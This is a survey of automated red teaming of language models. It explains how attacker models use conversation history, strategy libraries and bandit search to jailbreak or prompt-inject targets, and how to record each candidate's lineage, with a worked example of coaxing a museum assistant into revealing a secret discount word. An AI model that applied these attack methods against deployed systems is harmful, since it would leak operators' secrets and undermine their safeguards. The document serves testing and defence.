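PAIR's helper sees the full refinement history of its stream. Chao and colleagues ran streams of only three steps, so the helper saw at most two earlier attempts, fewer than a window of four would allow.

*Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues at Meta, 2024) describes a helper that holds a live conversation with the target. Before each message, the helper writes an observation about the last reply, a thought about progress towards the goal and a strategy. The software keeps these notes in the helper's history along with the conversation, but the target sees only the conversation. The helper receives no scores, because the judge reads the conversation only after it has ended.

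GOAT stopped every conversation after five turns so that it would fit in 4,096 tokens, the context window of Llama 2 7B and the smallest of any target. With ten conversations per goal, GOAT succeeded on 97% of 100 goals against Llama 3.1 8B and 88% against GPT-4 Turbo. One unsafe reply in any of the ten conversations counted as success, so the helper had up to 50 chances at each goal. GOAT also beat Crescendo, an earlier method that escalates a conversation gradually, against every target. The two methods differ in their instructions and techniques as well as in what the helper reads, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the history.

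The helper and the target can read the conversation in different languages. Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, tested targets in seven languages but kept the helper in English, because it wrote worse prompts in the others. Their software translated each message for the target and each reply for the helper, keeping a separate copy of the conversation for each. Averaged over six targets, 41% of the English conversations and 71% of the Japanese ones contained an unsafe reply within five turns. The helper can miss a clue in a reply if the translation obscures it.

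Chen and colleagues needed much longer runs. To train a model against strong attacks, they ran eight searches of 30 rounds each for every training example, or 240 attempts per example. Each search keeps its initial message and its three most recent exchanges. The helper sees the candidates, replies and scores from these, along with the judge's explanations and suggestions for the next attempt. The goal is part of the helper's fixed instructions, so the helper always sees it.

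Based on the museum's token figures, this window would cut the helper's input for one training example from about 3.1 million tokens to 0.9 million. Across the training set's 19,157 examples, it would save about 43 billion tokens, before accounting for caching.

For their final evaluation, Chen and colleagues used a different search, with up to 800 attempts per task. The helper reads up to eight earlier candidates, which the software samples from a stored pool, so its input stays about the same size however long the search continues. They estimate that running this evaluation on all 80 tasks with inexpensive current models would cost under $200, even if every attempt fails.

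### Reasons to show less

Cost matters a great deal for a whole training set but much less for a single goal. At an illustrative price of $1 per million input tokens, the museum's most expensive design would cost $3.34 per rule.

A better reason to shorten the history may be that failed attempts lead to similar ones. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested reasoning models with incorrect draft solutions in their context. The models did worse than when they started from scratch, and their new solutions resembled the faulty drafts, even when the drafts were labeled as wrong. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, got steadily worse as it revised its own answers. Two remedies helped, but neither brought performance back to the level of starting from scratch.

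The repetition in PAIR's longest streams fits this pattern. But the danger may be smaller in red teaming than in reasoning problems, because even a failed candidate gives the helper new information about the target, while a faulty draft of a solution may provide nothing new.

Models also tend to use long inputs less well. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models answering questions about documents at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median loss at the longer length was 10.4 percentage points. Three large Llama 3 models lost more than 25 points, and one model lost nothing.

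Having more irrelevant text to search through could explain some of that loss, but *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that performance can fall with length even when a model can retrieve everything it needs and there are no distractions. The tests covered five models and four tasks.

The size of the effect depends on the model. In *FronTalk* (2026), a benchmark in which models write web pages over many turns of conversation, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled long histories fairly well, while Claude 4 Sonnet did much worse in later turns. On a subset of 12 conversations, Claude's results improved with a smaller context window, even one of 10,000 tokens.

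These findings matter mainly for long streams. With the museum's figures, a three-step stream never exceeds 3,100 tokens, while the 90-step stream ends at 72,700, between the two lengths in the document study. *SecPO* allowed 2,048 tokens for the helper's output and 1,536 for the target's reply, so a full history could have reached about 100,000 tokens by the last round. However, none of the three long-input studies tested the writing of adversarial prompts, and several of the models they name are well over a year old, so a tester should check whether the helper they use has the same weakness.

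Evidence from red teaming itself points the same way. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, took conversations that had failed after five turns and gave the helper five more. They compared three starting points:

- the end of the whole failed conversation
- the highest-scoring turn, with everything that came before it
- the same turn, with only the latest messages needed to reach that score again.

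The tests covered six targets, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna. With X-Teaming, a method that uses several cooperating models as the helper, continuing from the whole conversation raised the success rate by an average of 8.8 percentage points. Going back to the best turn raised it by 10.5 points, and going back and also shortening the history raised it by 17.4. With a second method, ActorBreaker, the same three approaches raised it by 14.2, 14.2 and 19.2 points.

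A better-focused helper may explain only part of this, because shortening the conversation also removed the earlier turns from the target's view. To find the shortest version that worked, the researchers also had to replay parts of the conversation, which took extra queries and produced new replies.

### What a short window loses

Suppose the assistant mentions in its third reply that staff enter their word on the last checkout page. With a window of four attempts, the helper can use this clue when it writes attempts four to seven. From the eighth attempt on, the helper no longer sees the clue and may waste queries finding it again. Showing the highest-scoring attempts instead might not help, because the reply containing the clue may have scored only 2.

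Looking back at a successful run can make this loss seem smaller than it is. In five-turn X-Teaming attacks that succeeded, Wei and colleagues found that the last 51% of the messages, on average, were enough to reach the same score again. But they point out that the helper may have needed the earlier turns to discover the later messages. One of their training experiments supports this. Giving a helper reduced credit for the early messages in a successful attack improved its results in all nine comparisons, while giving it no credit for them improved its results in five and worsened them in four.

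Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Remember, Retry*, measured more directly what a helper loses by forgetting its failures. Their helper holds a live conversation with the target. If a turn fails to raise the judge's score, the software removes it from the conversation history that the target reads, but the helper keeps a summary of what failed and why in its refinement history.

They compared this design with three variants. In the rates below, a goal counts as reached if any of five runs succeeded. Each run was limited to 20 queries.

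| Treatment of a failed turn | Goals reached | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Target forgets it; helper keeps a summary | 51.1% | 6,092 |
| Both forget it; helper gets the judge's explanation | 48.3% | 6,277 |
| Both forget it | 36.1% | 7,570 |
| Target remembers it; helper keeps a summary | 35.6% | 6,201 |

When neither model could see the failed turns, the success rate was 15 points lower than in the full design. This variant also used the most tokens, probably because the helper kept trying similar prompts. The low rate in the last row fits Kour and colleagues' result that a target was harder to persuade when it could see its earlier refusals.

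The helper in the second row received the judge's reason for the failure but not the failed exchange, and did almost as well as the helper with a summary. This suggests that the reason is the part of a failed attempt worth keeping. A tester might therefore get most of the benefit of remembering failures without filling the context with faulty examples that the helper could imitate.

The differences are less precise than they look because each rate averages two benchmarks, one of which appears to have only 15 tasks, since all its published success rates are multiples of one fifteenth. A single task in that benchmark changes the average by more than three points, which is more than the gap between the first two rows. The target models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, are also old.

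The design also requires that the tester be able to edit the conversation the target reads. Many programming interfaces allow this, but a museum visitor typing into a web page normally can't. Novikova and colleagues suggest that developers keep their own record of refused requests on the server, so that deleting a refusal from the conversation no longer hides it.

Which material the software selects for the helper can matter as much as how much it selects. In *Agent Against Agent* (2026), filtering irrelevant strategies out of a library shortened the helper's input by 43% in tests with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 61% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, without lowering the success rate. *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) reports that success fell from 93% to 79% when the software chose the helper's memories at random.

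Keeping a clue takes few tokens once someone has recognised it. If the museum's software carried a 50-token note about the checkout page from the fourth attempt to the ninetieth, the note would add 4,350 tokens to the 415,000 that the windowed run uses. Recognising the clue is harder, and a helper that takes its own notes can get it wrong. In some of Novikova and colleagues' failed runs, the helper repeatedly changed the subject and the summary recorded the new subject as the promising one, so the original goal gradually disappeared. Keeping the goal in the fixed instructions would guard against that error, but the helper could still read the third reply and fail to note the checkout page.

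## What the helper remembers from earlier runs

A helper that uses PAIR starts every goal with the same instructions and an empty history. For example, it might spend twenty attempts on the museum's first rule and learn that the assistant refuses direct questions but talks freely about how the checkout works. The software deletes that history when it moves on to the second rule, so the helper has to discover this again.

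*Agent Against Agent* attributes much of the gap between prompted and trained helpers to this waste. Training stores what a helper learns from thousands of attempts in its parameters, while a prompted helper loses what it learned when the run ends.

Showing the helper every earlier run would take a lot of computation and might make its prompts worse, so testers have to choose what to carry over. The simplest option is to give the helper a few previously successful prompts as examples. The software can also write short summaries of earlier runs, or build a library of general strategies and retrieve the ones that suit the goal. It can also learn a rule for what to show, based on which material has led to successes.

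### Successful prompts as examples

In *FLIRT* (2023), Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues at Amazon keep a short list of example prompts in the helper's instructions. People write the first examples. After that, whenever the helper writes a prompt that succeeds, a rule decides whether it takes the place of an existing example. The researchers compared four rules:

- First in, first out (FIFO): the new prompt joins the end of the list and the oldest example drops out. After a few successes none of the human examples is left, and the prompts can drift from their original purpose.
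- Last in, first out (LIFO): the new prompt replaces only the most recent addition. The other examples stay, which keeps the helper close to what people wrote.
- Scoring: the new prompt replaces the lowest-scoring example if its own score is higher.
- Scoring-LIFO: the new prompt can replace only the most recent addition, and only if the list's score improves. If the list goes too long without a change, the software forces one.

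The score of a list X can combine several aims:

Score(X) = λ₁O₁(X) + λ₂O₂(X) + …

Each O measures one aim, such as how unsafe the judge found the results or how much the examples differ, and each λ is a weight. When variety is one of the aims, the software tries the new prompt in every position in the list and keeps the list with the highest score, which may be the old list.

Most tests targeted image generators. The table shows results for the standard version of Stable Diffusion, with 1,000 attempts for each of three sets of human examples. For these results, the scoring rules considered only success. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the possible number of different successful prompts per 1,000 attempts.

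| Rule | Success per attempt | Unique prompts | Different successful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIFO | 54.2% | 40.3% | at most 403 |
| LIFO | 63.1% | 94.2% | 573 to 631 |
| Scoring | 85.2% | 57.1% | 423 to 571 |
| Scoring-LIFO | 69.7% | 97.3% | 670 to 697 |
| Random examples (2022 method) | 33.6% | 97.8% | 314 to 336 |

Scoring had the highest success rate, but the helper often repeated prompts that had already worked. Scoring-LIFO succeeded less often but found at least 99 more distinct successful prompts. Giving variety more weight in the score also made the prompts more varied but less successful.

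Counting unique prompts misses near-copies, however. In *Be a Multitude to Itself*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried the same four rules on seven text models and measured how much the prompts differed in meaning. LIFO now produced the least varied prompts (0.14) and scoring the most varied (0.46). Scoring also succeeded more often than LIFO (45% against 32%). The helper and the seeds were different too, so the new measure may explain only part of the reversal. Still, a rule that does well in one set-up may not do well in another.

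Li and colleagues' method shows the helper one high-scoring and one low-scoring example, so that it doesn't just copy the successful one. The method reached 67% success with a variety score of 0.49. They also added new material to the instructions, so the low-scoring example may not explain these results.

*The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) describes how Amazon tested its own models with an adapted version of FLIRT. This version starts with prompts that human evaluators identified and feeds successful prompts into the next round. Amazon used it to look for unnecessary refusals as well as unsafe replies.

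### Libraries of strategies

An example prompt is specific to the goal it was written for, but a strategy library stores the general idea behind the prompt, which the helper can apply to other goals.

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind. The software compares two attempts from its log. If the second scored higher, a language model describes what changed, and the software files that description as a strategy under the target's reply to the weaker attempt. When a target later gives a similar reply, the software finds the closest entries, picks the strategies that had raised the score most and adds them to the helper's instructions. If none of them had raised the score by at least two points, the software instructs the helper to avoid them and try something else.

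In the museum's case, if the assistant replied that staff have a discount word it can't share, the system would retrieve strategies that had once improved on a similar refusal. The first attempt at a new goal gets no strategies, because there is no reply to search with yet.

AutoDAN-Turbo reached 57.7% of goals on average across eight target models, compared with 33.1% for the next best method. The goals came from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests, and its library had already learned from all of them. But Liu and colleagues gave the other methods the same total number of rounds, and AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate fell by less than 4% on requests its library hadn't seen. Familiarity with the test requests therefore explains little of the result. All eight target models are now long out of date.

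*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also records how well each strategy works. Its library starts with four methods that people devised, and a language model adds eight more, partly by reading research papers. For each goal, another model chooses which methods to apply. It receives similar earlier cases, along with the success rate and cost of each method and combination.

The researchers removed parts of this system in tests against GPT-4o:

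| How the software chose methods | Goals reached | Model calls per goal |
|---|---|---|
| A model with memory | 69% | 16 |
| A model without memory | 43% | 24 |
| At random | 12% | 20 |

A model choosing without memory did much better than chance, and memory added 26 points while reducing the number of calls. The memory fills up during the test, so goals near the end of the list get more help than those at the start. A tester who wants to compare goals should therefore put them in random order.

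### PIMiner

PIMiner, the system in *Agent Against Agent*, combines a strategy library with summaries of recent cases. It tests for prompt injection. Each test case consists of a user's request, a place in the material the agent will read where the helper can plant text, and an action that the text should trigger. The helper gets up to ten attempts per case and draws on three levels of memory:

- The history of the current case holds the earlier candidates, the visible part of the target's behaviour, the outcomes and the helper's own analyses of what went wrong.
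- The dataset memory holds summaries of earlier cases in the same dataset, with the same target. Each summary gives the task, a shortened version of the material, the last candidate and the helper's closing analysis. All the summaries together are limited to 20,000 characters, or roughly 5,000 tokens.
- The strategy library carries over between datasets and targets. Each strategy has its own file, which describes the general approach, the targets and tasks it suits, examples that worked and conditions in which to expect failure.

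Before the first attempt, a router model chooses up to three strategies for the case. It reads only each file's examples and the parts about where the strategy applies. The helper then reads the chosen files in full. The router can also choose a blank template, which instructs the helper to start from scratch. The router is the filter mentioned earlier, which greatly shortened the helper's input. Of the two helpers in that test, one scored 1.2 points lower with the router and the other scored 7.5 points higher.

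PIMiner works on five cases at a time and starts another as soon as one finishes. For each new case, it can use the summaries of all the finished ones, so the dataset memory helps most towards the end.

After the last case, a digester model updates the library. It reads all the successes before sorting any of them, so it can group those that worked for the same reason. When a success fits an existing strategy, the digester adds it to that strategy's file as another example. If the success shows that the strategy works more widely than the file states, the digester also broadens the description. It creates a new file only when no existing strategy explains the success.

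The digester then reviews the failures. If a strategy failed where its file predicted success, the digester narrows the description or adds a condition under which to expect failure. For example, it might note in the museum's library that questions about procedures worked for rules about prices but failed for rules about staff records. Every edit must cite an actual attempt. Because failures also lead to edits, a dataset with no successes can still improve the library.

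The helper's instructions have a fixed part and a changing part. The fixed part describes the helper's role, the format of its answers and the steps to follow. A separate file of standing rules lists what a good analysis must contain. The helper receives the fixed part and the rules once, at the start of a session. The changing part contains the strategies, the summaries, the case and the history. After the first attempt, the software can send only the newest result because the rest is already in the session.

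This arrangement suits prompt caching. About 80% of the helper's 78 million input tokens during training came from the cache. Training still cost an estimated $147, including $115 for the helper. The $20 figure emphasised in the paper covers only the queries to the targets, because a subscription paid for everything else.

#### Results and ablations

PIMiner learned from 20 cases in each of two datasets, AgentDojo and IPIArena, the second of which comes from the prompt-injection contest with 464 participants. It worked through each case with four targets, making 160 combinations. The researchers then froze the library and tested it on new cases. Claude Opus 4.7 was the helper, and the figures are the share of cases in which at least one of ten attempts succeeded.

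| Target | Used in training? | IPIArena (21 cases) | AgentDojo (30 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.2% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | No | 61.9% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 42.9% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 4.8% | 3.3% |

The library remained useful on some targets it hadn't learned from, but against Claude Opus 4.5 it succeeded on only one case in each dataset. The test sets are small, so each IPIArena case is worth almost five points, and all four targets are more than a year old.

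The ablations show more directly what memory adds, because they keep the targets and the number of attempts the same. The helpers were two cheaper models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the four targets were outside the training set. Using the dataset memory and the library together raised the average success rate by 19.8 points with Haiku and 17.8 with Sonnet, compared with a helper that saw only the current case. Either one alone also raised the rate, but by less. A tester without a library can therefore still benefit from summaries, which need no training phase.

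The library also helped models from other companies. When the researchers gave it to a PAIR helper running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, its success rate against GPT-4o-mini rose from 14% to 52%.

PIMiner had mixed results compared with PISmith, which trains a separate helper for each target. On AgentDojo, PIMiner did better against GPT-5-nano (53% against 38%), somewhat worse against GPT-4o-mini (73% against 78%) and much worse against GPT-4.1-nano (63% against 81%). Its main advantage over a trained helper is that a tester can use the same library on a new target straight away.

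### Learning what to show

In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues at Capital One (2026) store what they learn from earlier runs outside the helper's instructions. They start from a public collection of 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics that people had used online. The software puts one request and one tactic into a template, and the helper writes a prompt from them. An earlier method, WildTeaming, picks the request and tactic at random, while Zymet and colleagues use a contextual bandit to choose them.

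A bandit problem is like choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. A player who always plays the machine that has paid best so far may miss a better one, but trying new machines costs money. In a contextual bandit, each option has known features that help predict its payout. Here, the options are pairs of ingredients and the payout is a successful attempt.

The collection allows more than 670 million pairs, so the software can't try each one. It represents each ingredient by ten numbers that reflect its meaning, and trains a small neural network, with 2,201 weights, to predict a pair's success from those numbers. For example, if the museum had a list of topics and a list of writing styles, and several pairs about the checkout did well, the network would also give higher scores to untried pairs about the checkout.

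Each trial goes as follows:

1. The software draws 500 pairs at random.
2. For each pair, the network estimates the expected reward μ and the uncertainty σ².
3. The software draws a score for each pair from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and picks the pair with the highest score.
4. The helper writes a prompt from that pair, the target replies and a judge decides whether the attempt succeeded.
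5. The network updates its weights. If the attempt succeeded, the software blocks that exact pair from future use.

Because step 3 draws at random, a pair with a mean of 0.2 and high uncertainty will sometimes beat one with a mean of 0.4 and low uncertainty. A setting called λ controls how large the uncertainty is. The researchers tested a high value, which makes the search explore widely, and a low one, which concentrates it on what has worked.

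They ran 10,000 trials with each method against three open models, all now old. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B. Higher similarity means the successful prompts were more alike.

| Choice of ingredients | Successful attempts | Different requests among them | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,830 (18.3%) | 1,763 | 0.266 |
| Bandit, wide exploration | 2,465 (24.7%) | 2,240 | 0.269 |
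| Bandit, narrow exploration | 5,579 (55.8%) | 1,900 | 0.353 |

Compared with random choice, the narrow setting produced 3,749 more successes and covered 137 more requests, while the wide setting produced 635 more successes and covered 477 more requests. A developer who wants to know which kinds of request a model wrongly answers would learn more from the wide setting, despite its much lower success rate. The narrow setting still used about twice as many different tactics as random choice, so it narrowed the range of subjects more than the range of methods.

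Giving the helper three tactics at a time partly made up for this. The narrow setting then produced fewer successes (3,711), but they covered 2,725 requests and varied more in subject.

The bandit took about as long to run as random choice. It also adds nothing to the helper's input, since the network's weights hold everything it has learned. But people can't read those weights, whereas they can open a PIMiner file and see why the software recommends a strategy.

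### Problems that memory can cause

Memory can narrow the range of strategies a helper uses, as the bandit's results show. PIMiner's final library had seven strategies, and two of them supplied about 80% of the examples. The router's instructions probably reinforce this, because they allow the blank template only when no existing strategy plausibly fits. The helper may depart from the strategies it reads, but it rarely has to start without one. A simple precaution is to run some of the tests with an empty memory and check whether they find weaknesses that the other runs miss.

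Lessons can also go out of date when the target changes. Zymet and colleagues took a bandit trained on Mistral 7B and used it on Llama 3 70B without further training. With narrow exploration, it succeeded in 25.4% of attempts, compared with 45.0% for a bandit trained on Llama. With wide exploration, the transferred bandit did slightly better than the Llama-trained one, at 18.4% compared with 15.5%. However, the figures for the Llama-trained bandits include early trials in which the network had learned almost nothing, so the comparison favors the transferred bandits. Every transferred bandit still beat random choice, which succeeded in 8.8% of attempts.

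If a prompt that once revealed the museum's discount word stops working after an update, the weakness may be gone, or the old prompt may just not suit the new model. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, try to tell these apart by storing an explanation with each strategy. Each entry records why an attack works, what condition it depends on and what evidence would disprove the explanation. For the museum, an entry might record that the assistant accepts visitors' claims to work there, and that the attack depends on there being no staff login. This explanation implies that the attack will fail if the museum adds a login.

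These explanations carried over to other targets with varying success. On average, entries learned on one model were 88% as successful on another as entries learned on the target itself. But entries from MiniMax M2.7 succeeded only 43% of the time on Kimi K2.6, compared with 71% for entries learned on Kimi itself. Changing only the software that runs the model as an agent lowered the success rate by 6 to 9 points. A library should therefore record the version of the whole system each entry was learned on, including the software around the model.

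Success during learning was also a poor predictor of success on new cases. Mao and colleagues have a critic model review the library every ten rounds. In one test, removing the critic lowered the success rate during learning only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but lowered success on new cases by 17.8 points.

Comparisons between methods often exaggerate the benefit of memory, because the methods start with different resources. Zhou and colleagues report that AutoDAN-Turbo needed 6 queries per goal against GPT-4o, while PAIR needed 27. But AutoDAN-Turbo had used another 60,000 queries to build its library, which adds 250 queries per goal when spread over the 240 goals in the test. AutoRedTeamer needed only 82 queries to prepare, but its library already contained strong attacks designed by people. AutoRedTeamer achieved 28% of goals against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one of the human-written prompts it started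 with achieved 14% on its own.

Zymet and colleagues' comparison on HarmBench has a similar problem. Their bandit succeeded on 93.4% of goals against Llama 3 70B, compared with 67.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo and 21.5% for PAIR, both figures taken from the AutoDAN-Turbo paper. The bandit had 13,311 human tactics and 10,000 practice trials. It also had 150 attempts per goal, checked by the same judge that decided the final result, while AutoDAN-Turbo stopped when a different model gave a high enough score. If random choice succeeded in 8.8% of attempts here too, and the attempts were independent, it would reach almost every goal within 150 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, but the comparison can't show what the bandit added without a random-choice baseline.

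The choice of helper can also account for much of the difference between methods. Mao and colleagues' method reached 85.6% on one benchmark against DeepSeek V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.8 as the helper, while the best of the other methods reached 70.0% with Qwen 3.7 Max. When Mao and colleagues' method also used Qwen, it reached the same 70.0% on that benchmark, but still led clearly on a second and by one point on a third. On the third benchmark, replaying its published attacks without any learning did slightly better on average than the full method with the stronger helpers.

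## Recording where each candidate came from

Every edit to PIMiner's strategy library must cite an actual attempt, so the software has to store its attempts and record how each one was produced. The museum needs the same kind of records now that its forty-first candidate has made the assistant reveal the discount word.

A candidate's provenance record stores facts about how the candidate was produced. Part of that record is its lineage, the chain or graph of parents it descends from. For example, the lineage might show that candidate 41 came from candidate 17. The rest of the record would show that an employee picked candidate 17 and that the helper had read a note about the checkout page.

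Version control software such as Git records who saved each version of a collection of files, when they saved it, and which lines changed. If the museum kept its prompts under version control, it could restore Monday's collection and see that someone added candidate 41 on Thursday. But it couldn't see that candidate 41 came from candidate 17 unless somebody had written that into the file.

Watermarking slightly alters a model's choice of words so that a detector can recognise the model's text. Because the watermark is in the text itself, it helps when a prompt turns up without its record. But it could at most show that the helper probably wrote candidate 41, not what the helper had read. Heavy editing can also remove it.

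### What a useful record contains

The table records the last three generations of the museum's successful candidate. The temperature setting controls how much a model's output varies from one call to the next.

| Field | Candidate 3 | Candidate 17 | Candidate 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3, through a note on its reply | Candidate 17 |
| Change | Asks how staff buy tickets, not which discounts exist | Asks what the last checkout page looks like | Asks for an example of that page as an employee would complete it |
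| Helper | March version, temperature 1.0 | Same | Same |
| What the helper read | Instructions; attempts 1 and 2 | Instructions; attempts 13 to 16; the checkout note | Instructions; the checkout note; attempt 17 |
| Target | Assistant version 12, temperature 0.7, no filter | Same | Same |
| Reply | Mentions that staff enter their word on the last checkout page | Describes the page but withholds the word | Gives the example, with the word in it |
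| Search for the word | Absent | Absent | Present |
| Model judge (0 to 10) | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Human edits | None | None | J. Moss chose candidate 17 to develop, then cut a sentence from the helper's draft |

Candidate 17 shows why the museum should save the exact text the helper read. The helper had read attempt 16, but the new idea came from a note about a reply fourteen attempts earlier. Someone who saw only the order of the prompts would assume that candidate 17 came from candidate 16. Recording a rule such as "show the latest four attempts" wouldn't reveal the source either, because the helper was shown the note in addition to those four.

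Saving the full text takes little storage. In the museum's 90-step run with a window of four, the helper reads 415,000 tokens in total, or about two megabytes of plain text. The software could store even less by saving each attempt once and listing which attempts went into each prompt.

A provider may update a model without changing its name, so the record should give a dated version wherever the provider offers one. For the target, it should also identify the version of the instructions and filters. The record should include the judge's version too, because a new judge might score the reply to candidate 17 as a 6 instead of a 4.

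### A shared vocabulary

The World Wide Web Consortium, which publishes standards for the web, has a general vocabulary for records of this kind. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines these terms:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects. Candidates, replies, notes and the helper's instructions are all entities.
- An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities. Examples are one call to the helper, one scoring by the judge and one edit by an employee.
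- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. People and organisations can be agents, and so can running software such as the helper.
- A derivation links a new entity to an earlier one that influenced it.

An entity has fixed aspects, so an edited prompt is best treated as a new entity. The museum should keep the helper's draft as 41a and J. Moss's version as 41b, and record 41b as a revision of 41a. W3C uses "revision" to mean a derivation that produces a revised version of an original. If the museum overwrote the draft, no one could check what the edit changed.

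W3C also distinguishes using an entity from deriving something from it. If a painter mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas, the painting doesn't derive from that paint. Similarly, the helper used attempts 13 to 16 when it wrote candidate 17, but the candidate may not derive from any of them.

The standard does not specify how to decide whether a derivation exists. The answer is usually obvious when the helper's context contains only one parent. If it contains eight, the museum could ask the helper which attempts it built on, though a model's account of its own reasons can be wrong. A stronger test is to remove the suspected parent from the context, have the helper write several more candidates, and see whether the idea disappears. This takes many more calls, so it probably makes sense only for important candidates.

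According to the documentation for prov, a Python library for the standard, a provenance record is someone's account of what happened, and two people's accounts can conflict without either being invalid. It therefore helps to separate facts that software can log, such as what the helper read, from judgements, such as which prompts were a candidate's parents, and to record who made each judgement.

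In W3C's terms, an agent can also act on behalf of another, which keeps some responsibility for the outcome. The helper acts on behalf of J. Moss, who acts on behalf of the museum. If a test went wrong, for example by filling the assistant with fake bookings, the museum couldn't blame the helper alone.

### The shapes that lineage takes

The simplest lineage is a chain, in which each candidate has one parent and at most one child. Each of PAIR's parallel streams is roughly a separate chain, although the helper sees the whole stream and may return to an idea from two steps back.

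When the software keeps several rewrites of the same prompt, the lineage becomes a tree, as in TAP. Every candidate still has one parent, so a reader can trace its ancestry by following the parent links. Pruned branches belong in the record too, because they show which changes failed.

When a candidate has two parents, the tree becomes a graph. Suppose candidate 22 asked about group bookings in the voice of a teacher, and the helper later combined that voice with candidate 17's question about the checkout page. The new candidate descends from both. Methods that assemble prompts from parts routinely produce such candidates. Zymet and colleagues' software, for example, built each prompt from a harmful request and a tactic, so every candidate had at least two parents. The graph can't contain loops, since no candidate can be its own ancestor. Software that offers only a single "parent" field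 will lose half the ancestry of a candidate with two parents.

Rewinding a conversation creates another kind of branch. Suppose the software runs a five-turn conversation with the target, then returns to the end of turn three and sends different messages for turns four and five. If it stores both versions in full, the database contains ten turns, but the target answered only seven. Counting stored turns would therefore overstate the number of attempts, so the record should mark the copied turns and the point where the versions split. It should also note whether the target could still see the abandoned turns.

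Candidates that share an ancestor also tend to succeed or fail together, which affects how many independent weaknesses a set of successes represents.

### How a grid can erase its own history

Some methods discard a candidate's ancestors as they run. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) searches for prompts that are both effective and varied by filling a grid, with ten risk categories, such as fraud, on one side and ten attack styles, such as role play, on the other. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. A museum could replace the risk categories with its own rules.

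Each iteration goes as follows:

1. The software picks a prompt from the grid at random to be the parent, then picks a different cell to improve. It favours cells whose current prompts work poorly.
2. The helper rewrites the parent twice, first to fit the new cell's category of risk and then to fit its style.
3. If the result is too close to the parent's wording, the software drops it.
4. The target replies, and a judge decides whether this reply is more unsafe than the reply to the prompt already in the cell. It makes the comparison several times, with the order swapped, and the majority decides.
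5. If the new prompt wins, it replaces the old one.

After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. All four are old, small models. These percentages cover only the prompts that survived, so they can't be compared with a success rate over all attempts.

Samvelyan and colleagues chose this design because a prompt that works for one category may need only small changes to work for another. They compared the full method with two simpler versions, using Llama 2 7B as the target. One version wrote each new prompt from scratch, and the other took each parent from the same cell as the candidate. Both did worse than the full method. This suggests that prompts from other parts of the grid are useful parents, although the experiment compared whole methods and didn't trace individual prompts.

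The same design makes it easy to lose track of which prompt each candidate came from. The search can continue from the current grid alone, and the grid holds at most 100 prompts after 2,000 iterations, so at least 1,900 candidates are gone by the end. A missing prompt may have been the parent of several that remain.

To preserve each candidate's ancestry, the system can give every candidate a permanent ID when the helper writes it, add the candidate and its parent's ID to a log that nobody deletes from, and store only IDs in the grid. Replacing a prompt then changes one entry in the grid and nothing in the log. A list of each cell's former prompts wouldn't preserve ancestry, because a candidate's parent always comes from another cell.

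*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lists the loss of information as one of three flaws in the original design. Its version lets each cell hold many prompts, along with their replies and scores. The judge gives the probability that a reply is unsafe, and the software adds every prompt that scores above 0.6 without removing any. Because the judge scores each prompt separately, the software doesn't have to compare every new prompt with all those already in the cell.

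Against Ministral 8B, 1,000 iterations produced an average of 10,418 distinct prompts, compared with 100 for the original method. With one set of starting prompts, the success rate was 95.55%, compared with 54.36%. But the higher figure comes from a variant that uses the best-scoring of about a hundred prompts in each cell.

Keeping more prompts doesn't show which prompt each one came from, though. Dang and colleagues describe storing prompts, replies and scores, but no link from a prompt to its parent. The parent is probably still in the archive, but a tester would have to guess which of the 10,418 prompts it was. The archive is also missing failures. At 20 candidates per iteration, the helper wrote about 20,000, so roughly half were not saved, and some of those would show which changes made a prompt stop working.

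### What PyRIT and garak store

Many testers will rely on whatever record their software keeps. PyRIT is Microsoft's open framework for building red-teaming tests. Garak, a scanner that Nvidia supports, runs a large set of ready-made tests, or probes. Both save much more than a grid of winning prompts, but by default neither keeps a complete record of where each prompt came from.

The table draws on Microsoft's documentation for PyRIT and on the reference page for garak's *attempt* object.

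| Field | PyRIT | garak |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | The original's ID for copied messages; no field for the parent of a rewritten candidate | No field |
| Change made | Text before and after automatic conversion, with a list of the converters | The probe's name and any settings that differ from the defaults |
| Helper | Its model and instructions | No separate field |
| What the helper read | The helper's own conversation | No separate field |
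| Target | Model and settings, such as temperature | Type and name, in the run's settings |
| Replies and scores | Reply, errors, score and the reason for it | All replies, with scores from each detector |
| Human edits | Who added a seed; no field for later edits | No field |

PyRIT has good support for rewinding. According to Microsoft, the software copies the conversation under a new ID, gives each copied message a new ID and timestamp, and keeps the original message's ID. A tester can use the original ID to avoid counting the three shared turns twice. The copies' timestamps don't help with this because they show when the software made the copy. PyRIT can also list abandoned branches and the helper's conversations.

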